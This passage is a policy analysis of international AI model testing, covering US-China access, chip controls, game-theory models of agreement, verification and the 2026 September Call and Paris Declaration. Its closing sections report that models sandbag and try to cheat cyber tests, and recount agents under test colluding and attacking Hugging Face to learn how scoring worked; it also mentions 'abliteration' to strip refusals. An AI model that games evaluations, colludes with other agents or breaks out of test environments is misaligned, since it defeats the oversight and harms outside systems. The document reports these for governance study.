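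China has more legal power to get access to its developers' models, while American testers need the developers' consent. This difference matters less for models that are public. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it, as CAISI has done. A Chinese institute can do the same with an American open-weight model, but most leading American models are closed. To test those, it would have to use the commercial service, and the provider can refuse access.

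### How chip and export controls get in the way

Both governments restrict the technology that joint testing would use. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the tighter rules to strain the improved relationship between the two countries.

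Testing needs much less computing power than training, but it can still need a lot. The International Network's hacking exercise allowed ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so testing one model at one setting could have used almost 3 billion tokens. Chinese institutes could run such a test on domestic chips, so the controls would probably make it slower and more expensive but not impossible. They would also make the test conditions harder to match.

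Restrictions on particular organisations are a more direct obstacle. In 2025 the US government put Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send them controlled technology. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and the academy belongs to China's AI safety association. American testers can still send both organisations published guidance, but would need legal advice before sharing unpublished tools.

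China proposed similar barriers in October 2026, when it drafted export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public and access through websites and programming interfaces. A foreign institute could therefore probably test a Chinese model online, but a developer might need permission to give the institute unreleased weights.

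The dispute over Nvidia's H200 chips shows how a test can create suspicion. American rules from January 2026 required the chips to pass through the United States for testing before they went to China. Fudan University reports that this increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies by May, but in November Bessent still described a "paucity" of orders. A developer might be similarly suspicious if a rival government asked to test its unreleased model.

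### Should China take part in the technical work?

The best reason to include China is that its models reach people everywhere. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a public ranking, according to a Stanford report cited by Fudan University. Chinese developers also release many capable models with open weights, so poor testing in China can put people in other countries at risk. Bessent has complained that "dangerous" Chinese models are already helping cyberattackers. Better testing in China would reduce that danger even if China adopted it only out of self-interest.

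Including China at the general level would also have little downside, because the Network already publishes its guidance and Chinese testers can read it. By excluding China, the Network loses the chance to hear where its methods fail on Chinese models, in Chinese, or on Chinese testing software.

The best reason to exclude China from international testing is that the details of a severe-risk test are dangerous in themselves. Testers learn how to get the most out of a model, which is called capability elicitation, and a hostile state could use the same knowledge to carry out cyberattacks. Testers with wide access to a model also collect thousands of its answers, and a rival could train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. In spring 2026 the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of doing this on an industrial scale. Even an honest Chinese scientist might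 be unable to refuse a government request for the test records.

China's membership could also make the other countries less open with one another. Institutes that now exchange unpublished findings might stop if China received them too. The United States might withdraw, since CAISI takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence". The Network could then lose much of its useful work.

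The case against China's participation is convincing for unreleased models, dangerous prompts and elicitation methods. It is weak for record-keeping, statistics, checks on LLM judges, and tests of models that anyone can download. China could take part in that work without joining the Network, for example through a joint exercise with a few Network members.

Fraud would be a sensible first subject for joint testing. In Shenzhen, Xi said that cooperation with the United States against telecommunications and online fraud had produced results and could go further. An American and a Chinese institute could each test the same two open-weight models, one from each country, on English and Mandarin requests for help with scams. Neither would need secret access or restricted chips, and each could rerun the other's test. If they could not explain the differences between their scores, they would have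 little reason to attempt a joint test on biological weapons.

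## Why is agreement hard even when governments share a goal?

Two governments can both want to catch dangerous models before release and still fail to agree on testing. Each may want its own test to become the shared one. Or they may agree on a test and a pass mark, but each may then be tempted to go easy on its own companies. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why these two problems need different solutions.

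### Choosing a common method

Suppose countries A and B each have their own fraud test, with trained staff and software to run it. A common test would save both of them work, but each would prefer that the other switch. The table shows the score of each outcome for A, then for B. The scores are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's test | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
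| A uses B's test | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Both countries are better off with either common test than with none. If they settle on A's test, B gets only 2, but it would get 1 if it went back to its own test. Nobody has to police the agreement, because a country that leaves it is immediately worse off.

The countries still have to agree on which test to use. If they choose without talking and both follow the same strategy, the game's solution is for each to insist on its own test with a probability of 75%. They then end up with a common test only 37.5% of the time and average 1.75 each, which is less than either would get by accepting the other's test. Each would average 3 if they tossed a coin to choose the test, or if both used A's test for fraud and B's for hacking and the two subjects mattered equally.

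When two governments want to avoid incompatible tests but disagree about which alternative is best, they face what the political scientist Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls a dilemma of common aversions. A convention can solve it, much as traffic lights do. Drivers have a reason to stop at a red light even when no police are watching, because ignoring it risks an immediate crash.

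Who gives way depends largely on power. Another political scientist, Stephen Krasner, found in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that countries mostly argued about "which point along the Pareto frontier should be chosen". The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and both common tests are on it. Countries made joint rules for radio frequencies and telecommunications, where no country could get its way alone, but not for radio broadcasting or observing the Earth by satellite, where power was uneven and they disagreed about basic principles.

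In testing, a powerful country can get its way by publishing first. If A gives away good software for its test and trains other countries' staff, B can realistically choose only between 2 and 1. The International Network's heavy use of an American draft fits this pattern. Methods can also spread between rivals without any agreement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations were moving closer to American and British ones, though Chinese developers in general had not systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities.

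### Enforcing a threshold

Suppose governments A and B have agreed on a test and a pass mark, and each must block any of its own companies' models that fail.

| | B enforces | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A enforces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by being lax (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both end up lax and score 2 each, although both would score 3 if neither were lax. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Stein calls a dilemma of common interests. He argues that states need ways to monitor cheating and secure compliance to escape it. The temptation to be lax is realistic, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate over safety measures that slow their own industry, particularly if they think others are not taking comparable ones.

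Repetition can help countries cooperate. Suppose they face this choice with every new generation of models, and each responds to cheating by being lax in every later round. Let *w* be the weight a government gives the next round relative to the present one, so that *w* = 1 means it cares about both equally.

- If both always enforce, each gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*).
- If A cheats and B notices after one round, A gets 4 once and 2 from then on, or 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*).
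- Enforcing is at least as good for A if 3 ≥ 4 − 2*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5.

If B takes three rounds to notice, A gets the payoff of 4 three times. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 4 − 2*w*³, so *w* must be at least 0.79. If B has only a chance *q* of noticing in each round, *w* must be at least 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.8 when *q* is one in four.

The weight depends on both a government's patience and how likely it thinks the agreement is to last. A government that values the future as much as the present, but sees a 30% chance in each round that the agreement will collapse anyway, has a weight of 0.7. It would comply if the other side could detect cheating after one round, but not if detection took three rounds.

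*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, in which two rival powers pause the development of frontier AI. If the cost of monitoring is halved, cooperation lasts through month 31.8. If it is doubled, cooperation is impossible from the start. A pause is far more demanding than a testing rule, but in both cases cheaper and faster checks make a promise easier to keep.

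A summit can settle which testing method to use, since leaders only have to pick one and their testers will have reason to stick to it. A promise to enforce a threshold also needs verification, because leaders who sign it in good faith may still be tempted to break it when a domestic company's valuable model fails the test.

### Where the model misleads

Stein doubts that repetition often leads states to cooperate. The calculation assumes that the game has no known end. If both governments knew which round was the last, they would have no reason to enforce in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Stein adds that states worry about their survival, and that the stakes are usually high enough for fear of exploitation to prevent cooperation. The example supports this, because if being lax alone were worth 10 instead of 4, as it might be if it secured a lasting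 lead in AI, the required weight on future rounds would rise from 0.5 to 0.875.

The model may also overstate how hard agreement is. A government that lets a dangerous AI system through exposes its own citizens to it. If that risk lowered the value of being lax alone to 2.5, neither country would want to be lax while the other enforced. Each would need only reassurance that the other was enforcing too, which is much easier to provide than a punishment.

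Rivals may care about the gap between them as well as their own score. If B cared only about the gap, it would prefer no common test, which leaves them level, to A's test, which puts B two points behind. A country may also value the freedom to experiment with its own rules. And the two problems can overlap, because a government that wants to be lax can propose an easy test.

Lasting retaliation would be a poor policy. Joint exercises have shown that honest testers can get different scores, so one side may mistake a measurement error for cheating. If each round had a 5% chance of a false alarm, cooperation under this policy would more likely than not end by the fourteenth round. A sensible agreement would have both sides investigate a discrepancy before either responded to it.

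Perhaps the largest simplification is that each country is a single player. In reality, governments make the promises and companies hold the models.

### Developers control access

Bengio and colleagues reproduce figures showing that 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Most other governments have few domestic developers they can press for access to models. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), by the newsletter writer tomsmilton, reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. If so, every other government had to rely on what the Americans, the British or Anthropic chose to tell it about the model.

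Good relations do not guarantee full access either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from Britain's AISI, left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one part of its analysis because the institute could not see all of their written reasoning. Developers also have internal models that are more capable than their public ones.

One remedy would be for governments to agree on the minimum access each kind of test requires. A tester can check whether a model refuses fraud requests just by sending prompts. To find out what a criminal could do after retraining the model, the tester needs permission to retrain it. Deeper access makes some measurements more accurate but also creates more opportunities to steal or tamper with the model. Developers would have less reason to object if testers worked on the developers' own computers and asked only for the access the test required. The developer's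 home government would probably still have to make access compulsory, as the EU has largely done through its law and code.

### Results that governments keep secret

Governments have good reasons to hide details that could help an attacker, but secrecy makes even honest results hard to trust. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, accepts that the White House should classify some details of its model evaluations. It also warns that people may suspect favouritism when the government decides in secret to approve a model or hold one back. A foreign government would have even more reason to be suspicious, because it might be competing with the company that benefited.

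The usual remedy is to disclose results in tiers, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes. The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposes this for biology tests. Some information would be public, some would go only to networks of trusted experts, and some would not be shared externally. Information would move to a wider group only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm there. This is cautious, but if developers decide what counts as harmful, they may also withhold results that are merely embarrassing.

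*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that the British and American institutes decide in advance which categories of information to share with the International Network, which to always withhold, and which to consider case by case. Agreeing on these categories before a crisis would make it harder for an institute to cite security as a reason to withhold results only when they were inconvenient.

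Testers can also describe a dangerous test without revealing it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests that they explain how they built and validated their questions, and share background data and perhaps some made-up examples. Another institute could then judge whether the method was sound, but it could not confirm the score. This would help governments trust each other's results, but at least one outside tester would still need access.

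### Sharing a test can leak ability or spoil the test

A test may contain knowledge that improves the models it measures. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction raised scores on many tasks, so it was useful to testers, and developers later built it into some products. Techniques for eliciting hacking ability carry the same risk. Even a score alone can help a rival, because a team trying to build a dangerous ability needs some way to measure its progress.

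Publishing a test can also ruin it for everyone, because later models may train on the questions. According to the Canadian institute, withholding a few questions is not enough, since developers can use the published ones to generate similar questions for training. It therefore favours withholding a large proportion of the questions and having impartial bodies, such as the Network's members, hold them.

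For example, an institute could publish 200 of its 1,000 questions and keep 800 secret. If a model then scored 90% on the published questions and 70% on equally difficult secret ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the institute should rely on the lower score. Other countries would have to trust the institute that held the secret questions. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure testing environments, which suggest that a tester may be able to run private questions without exposing them.

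### Few countries have the staff and computing power

Only 11 jurisdictions have a testing body, and setting one up is expensive. ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), from Canada's innovation ministry, announces $50 million just to expand an existing institute. Skilled people may be harder to find than money. According to tomsmilton, the British institute recruited technical staff from American AI developers, which few poorer countries could do.

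Outsiders also struggle to check how developers build their models. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A government that wants to know how a training method affects safety therefore cannot easily repeat the training.

This weakens both kinds of agreement. A country without testers has little say in choosing a method and cannot tell whether others are enforcing a threshold. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared international computing cluster for safety research, similar to CERN. Members would split the cost and could all trust the equipment because they had built it together. But computing power has many uses, so members would need controls to stop anyone from using the cluster to develop dangerous systems.

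Countries could also divide the work. A small institute that specialised in tests in its country's languages would contribute something that larger partners lack, and would have a better claim to see their results in return. This would cost less than copying the British institute, though it would leave the severe-risk tests to the few countries that can afford them.

### A good score may not predict real use

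Even if governments solved all these problems, the number they agreed on could mean little. Bengio and colleagues identify three main limits of current evaluations.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can sometimes get multiple-choice questions right through shortcuts that would not help it with a real task. Dangerous abilities are also hard to test realistically, because the test might involve asking the model to do part of the dangerous work.

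Even a sound benchmark may not predict how a model behaves in use. In one experiment, language models trained to sound warmer were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. In a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

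Testers cannot foresee every way people will use a general-purpose model, so a threshold based on last year's list of dangers may miss an important one.

Models can also behave differently during a test, which makes their scores less reliable. In experiments, some have performed below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Two governments could therefore both enforce a threshold honestly and still allow the release of a dangerous model. Cheating can have the opposite effect and make a score overstate what a model can do. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating sometimes tried to break the rules of its cyber tests.

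Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Governments with the same goals can reasonably disagree about which mistake is worse, and shared tests will not settle that disagreement until they predict harm better.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends testing models for as long as they are in use. Governments could compare scores from before release with incidents afterwards, and drop the tests that failed to predict anything. This is probably the best available remedy, but it needs reliable incident reports, and it comes too late if the first incident is a catastrophe.

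### Which safety work can rivals share?

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues ask which areas of AI safety offer a similar bargain. They consider four risks of joint work: that it could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. The table summarises their reasoning.

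| Area of joint work | Main risks | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Inspectors learn about chips or security; a partner hides a weakness in the verification tool | Check only agreed facts; develop the tools in the open |
| Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks or incident definitions | A country steers the text to suit its own industry | Write down only what all sides already know |
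| Shared infrastructure, such as software or computing power | Partners misuse or tamper with it | Share general testing software; monitor joint equipment |
| Evaluations | Techniques for drawing out abilities leak; testers get privileged access | Choose less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

They judge verification research and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They argue for this ranking but do not try to measure the benefits of each area. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new, so the easiest work to share may also be the least valuable. Evaluations are also a broad category, and a joint test of whether models give biased answers may carry less risk than joint work on verifying chips.

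Scientists already work together more than their governments do. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign source of co-authors for American papers on AI safety, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it had kept that position, although most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommends bringing more technical experts into unofficial dialogues between the two countries. These experts could work out what an inspector needs to see before diplomats argue about inspections.

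### Can governments verify an agreement about AI?

A government may be afraid to restrain its own companies if it cannot see what its rivals are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether the parties can verify it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the paper, describes the ideal as a scheme that shows each side that the other is complying while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

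Members of the Open Skies Treaty, an arms control agreement, let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The aircraft could carry only approved sensors whose resolution the members had fixed in advance, so everyone knew how much the visitors could see. An AI inspector could similarly receive the answer to one agreed question, such as whether a developer ran a particular test, without seeing the model's internal workings.

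Researchers have proposed many methods for verifying compliance with an international AI agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten, in three groups. A country can use some of them alone, such as satellite images, power-use monitoring and information from whistleblowers. Others require permission to send inspectors, or an agreement about the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have paid less attention to combining these methods so that one covers the weaknesses of another.

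In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal technical tools for verification do not exist yet. They argue that physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often take their place. Verification therefore depends more on political will than on new inventions, but governments would have to grant the kind of access they are most reluctant to give.

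Much of this research concerns limits on building AI, for which inspectors would mainly need to find and monitor chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's paper explains that inspectors would also need to know what the resulting models can do. A testing agreement depends mostly on this knowledge, and satellites that can detect a large data centre cannot show whether a developer skipped an evaluation. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board does define verification to include checking whether developers carried out safety testing properly.

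*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* suggests several levels of verification. Governments could begin by reviewing each other's compliance records, then check how the models behave, and later explore technical tools such as privacy-preserving audits. The records would list the assessing body, the scope of its tests, the remaining risks and a review date. Records are the easiest evidence to share and to falsify, so they would be more credible if inspectors could repeat some of the tests.

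Suppose B reports 50 required tests in each round and has falsified five of them. If A's inspectors repeat five tests chosen at random, they have a 42% chance of including at least one false result. If they repeat ten, the chance is 69%. Assuming that a repeat always exposes a false result, B must give the next round a weight of at least 0.70 for honesty to be in its interest when five tests are repeated, but only 0.59 when ten are. A could therefore deter a fairly impatient government by repeating only a fifth of the tests. But inspectors can only repeat tests on models they know about, so the agreement would also have to require developers to declare the models they use internally.

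## Can a group of willing countries set the standard first?

A group of willing countries can probably set a standard for how testers report their results, because that requires little help from outsiders. It will struggle to make the leading developers submit to a test, since most of them are under US or Chinese jurisdiction. In September 2026, more than 20 governments called for mandatory testing. In November, nine governments and nine AI companies signed a less demanding text.

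### The incidents of summer 2026

In mid-2026 several AI systems under test broke into real computer systems outside the tests. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) describes a July case in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with some of its usual safeguards off. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Investigators concluded that the attack's main aim was to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

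The incident gave governments a new and awkward reason to care about testing, because the harm came from a test. Agreed rules on isolating test systems might have prevented it, though rules on scoring would not have.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the situation to the arms industry, arguing that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Five days later, on 21 September, Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models during the UN General Assembly in New York.

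### What the September Call asks for

The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
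3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

This goes further than any of the summit declarations and covers the two deepest levels of agreement, which are shared thresholds and a duty to test with verification. But the signatories mostly ask others to act. The first demand is addressed to companies, although only a government can make a test legally mandatory, and no signatory promises to pass a law that does so. EU members already have a duty to test under the AI Act, but most of the other signatories would probably need new legislation.

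By the launch, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries had signed, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list stayed open, and by 25 September it had grown to 26 countries, according to Perspektif. France joined on 23 September.

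The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland had still not signed on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Italy and Poland count as missing because von der Leyen's signature does not commit individual EU members.

The Call is some evidence that a text does not have to be vague to attract many countries. Its supporters include rich and poor countries on five continents, and its provisions go further than those of the New Delhi Declaration. However, a government with no frontier developers gives up very little by demanding that companies test their models.

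### What the Paris Declaration promises

President Emmanuel Macron of France took up the subject on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. He brought together representatives of eight countries, international bodies, companies and researchers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which Macron's office calls the Paris Call.

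The Declaration lists earlier work it builds on, including the Seoul company commitments, the September Call and the "G7 Evian AI meeting", held under France's presidency of the G7. It does not repeat any commitment on testing from Evian. If the G7 had agreed on a test or a pass mark there, Macron would presumably have used it in Paris.

The table sets out the passages on testing and incidents in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

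| Subject | What the signatories say | Level of agreement it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | They "are committed to establishing" it, with common technical standards and methods | Shared methods |
| Results | They "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standardized format | Shared reporting |
| Public repository | They will create one, which "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarks, risk assessments and stress-test results | Shared reporting; could help with shared methods |
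| International Network | They "recognize the role" it can play in making methods and results comparable | Could help with shared methods |
| National safety standards | They commit to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognize | A duty, but only where such a standard exists |
| Independent evaluation | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | None; each developer decides |
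| Serious incidents | They see value in classifying incidents in the same way, and in exploring a mechanism for cooperation | Shared vocabulary |

The agreement to publish results is the firmest of these promises for testing. At Bletchley, governments only planned to share results, and only with countries where a model would be deployed. In Paris, companies and governments agreed to publish their results in a form that lets readers compare them. They could start quickly by adopting the list of details that the International Network already tells testers to record.

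However, the exception for sensitive findings could undo much of the promise. The Declaration focuses on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. Testers have the best reasons to keep results on hacking and these weapons secret. The signatories did not decide who judges whether a finding is sensitive, so a developer could publish its reassuring results and withhold the rest.

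The commitment on independent evaluation is weaker than it looks. The September Call was for mandatory testing by evaluators with enough access. In Paris, developers promised to support outside evaluation "as appropriate", where it is appropriate and proportionate, and in line with existing arrangements. This wording lets companies that already admit outside testers carry on as before, and lets the others argue that their existing arrangements are appropriate.

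Developers made a firmer promise about emergencies, committing to mechanisms that can shut down any model they control, including during training and internal use. This promise would cover a case like the July attack, which began inside OpenAI before the models were released. It can't cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. For those, the developers only acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it no longer refuses requests.

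The signatories set no thresholds, deadline or budget, and named no body to write the framework. They did not mention the Geneva summit, although it would be an obvious place to present the framework. The Canadian Prime Minister's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The French and Dutch governments' versions add "verification" to that list, but give no procedure for one government to check another.

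### Who signed it

The Canadian government published a list of six governments and ten companies on the day of the meeting. The Dutch list, published a day later, has nine of each. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined, while the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed. The table compares the nine governments with the International Network and shows where the signatory companies have their headquarters.

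| Government | Member of the International Network? | Backed the September Call? | Signatory companies based there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | No | At launch | None |
| Canada | Yes | At launch | Cohere |
| Finland | Through the EU | At launch | None |
| France | Yes | Two days later | Mistral AI |
| Japan | Yes | Not at launch | None |
| Netherlands | Through the EU | At launch | None |
| Norway | No | At launch | None |
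| Sierra Leone | No | Not at launch | None |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Not at launch | Synthesia |

Only four of the Network's ten members signed in their own right. Australia, the EU as a body, Kenya and Singapore did not sign, although they had backed the September Call, in the EU's case through von der Leyen. South Korea and the United States did not sign either. This makes the Network an uncertain partner for the coalition. Britain coordinates the Network and could propose the standardized format to the other members, but the Network's guidance relies heavily on an American draft, and its American member has not endorsed the project.

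Britain signed the November text, although it had refused to sign the February 2025 statement in Paris, partly because it thought that statement neglected national security. The November text deals directly with cyberattacks and weapons. France and Britain now support the same text on testing, and both have institutes that could carry out some of the work.

Only Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia come from countries whose governments signed the Declaration. Of the other six companies, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters and Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators, so tests for weapons and hacking matter less for them than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

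*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did xAI, Amazon or any Chinese developer. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but his government did not sign. Google's absence matters particularly because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Britain could therefore pass a law that reached at least one frontier developer, if it were willing to risk the laboratory moving work elsewhere.

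### Does the Declaration lack teeth?

According to Stanciuc, the French think tank CeSIA, which works on preventing major risks from AI, criticised the Declaration for lacking enforcement power. Stanciuc also points out that the Declaration contains no shared risk limits. CeSIA had already made a similar complaint about the New Delhi summit in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

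Macron described the result more generously, saying that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, faster sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. His list of subjects is accurate, but it leaves out how much discretion the developers kept over independent evaluation.

CeSIA's criticism seems right. A signatory that ignores the Declaration faces no penalty, and without shared limits a company can publish an alarming score and release the model anyway. Still, Canada's list of civil society signatories includes other safety groups, among them SaferAI, which scored companies' safety frameworks harshly, and Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. A weak text can be useful if it produces the repository, because outsiders could then see which companies publish their results.

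The coalition's next opportunity may come through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and India. Britain will hold the presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. After the Paris meeting, the British government planned to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The nine governments would have a better chance of influencing that discussion if they brought a format that companies already used.

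At the same forum, dozens of countries signed a separate declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). More governments may be willing to start with a narrow subject that voters understand. A shared test of how models treat children would also avoid most of the secrets involved in testing for weapons.

### How a coalition's standard could spread

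On 2025 figures, the nine economies produce roughly a seventh of world output. With the rest of the EU, the group would produce more than a quarter, about as much as the United States. Developers would be reluctant to give up a market of either size.

Market size does not guarantee a test before release, however. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week worldwide for 20 weeks, until a better one replaces it, and that 15% of this comes from the coalition. The coalition demands a test that takes four weeks. Leaving aside the cost of the test itself, the developer has three choices:

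| Choice | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| Delay the release everywhere | $400 million |
| Release elsewhere at once, and in the coalition after the test | $60 million |
| Stay out of the coalition's market | $300 million |

The developer would choose to release the model outside the coalition first. The coalition would get its test, but a criminal in another country could use the model to attack a hospital in the coalition four weeks before the test was finished. A bigger coalition would not change the developer's choice, because delaying the release everywhere would always cost it more than delaying in only some countries.

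An access agreement could prevent delays by letting testers start before the planned release date. The British institute already tests unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If it ran tests that the whole coalition had agreed on, the developer would lose no sales and the other governments would not each need their own access. Developers would still have to consent, and might refuse if too many governments asked to see the full results.

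Governments can also promote the standard through their own purchasing. A health ministry could refuse to buy any model whose developer had not published its results in the coalition's format. This would require only a contract clause, which smaller countries could copy, and no legal authority over the developer. To avoid breaking trade rules, the ministry would have to ask the same of domestic and foreign suppliers. The requirement would reach fewer developers than a law, because those that sell nothing to governments could ignore it.

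### Why one European rule spread and another failed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation shows how a regional rule can spread. Since May 2018 it has applied to companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to consumers around the world. Brazil passed a similar law, also in 2018. Japan added protections for Europeans' data, and in January 2019 the EU let personal data flow there freely. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this spread the "Brussels effect".

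The EU's attempt to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions failed. From January 2012, airlines flying into or out of the EU had to hold permits for the emissions of the whole flight, including the part outside Europe. The EU's highest court had ruled this legal, but China forbade its airlines to take part without permission and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. In November 2012 the EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents, and the United States passed a law allowing its government to forbid American airlines to comply. In 2016 the UN's aviation agency agreed on a weaker global scheme, which the European attempt probably helped bring about.

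The American government disliked parts of the EU's data law but never banned companies from obeying it, and many companies found it easier to follow one set of rules. Airlines faced contradictory orders from two governments, and China could easily retaliate against Airbus. The EU was a large market in both cases, so market size does not explain the difference.

A standard format for test results looks more like the data law, since four American companies have already agreed to one in principle and preparing a second version for other markets would only create work. Compulsory testing of unreleased models seems closer to the airline rule. The American government could forbid a company to give foreign testers a model with strong hacking abilities, on plausible security grounds.

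### Jurisdiction and retaliation

Coalition members have little authority over most leading developers. They can regulate what a company sells in their markets, but they can't easily inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. The EU, which has the strongest legal powers through the AI Act, did not sign the Paris Declaration as a body, but its reach is wider than the coalition's. Google signed the EU's Code of Practice and xAI signed its safety chapter, although neither company signed in Paris. The coalition could base its common framework on the Code's requirements, since the declaration's signatories promised to build on existing frameworks.

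In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada in retaliation for its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. Most of the nine governments also depend on American chips and models, so the United States could threaten to restrict either. A small country might reasonably fear losing access to the best models more than using one that hasn't passed a common test.

Some researchers want to reduce this dependence. In November 2025 the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented a plan by Bengio, CeSIA and several universities and institutes for countries to pool computing power, data and talent to develop advanced AI together. Joint development would give members a frontier model they could inspect and fall back on if others cut off their access. But it would be expensive and would give them no authority over American or Chinese models.

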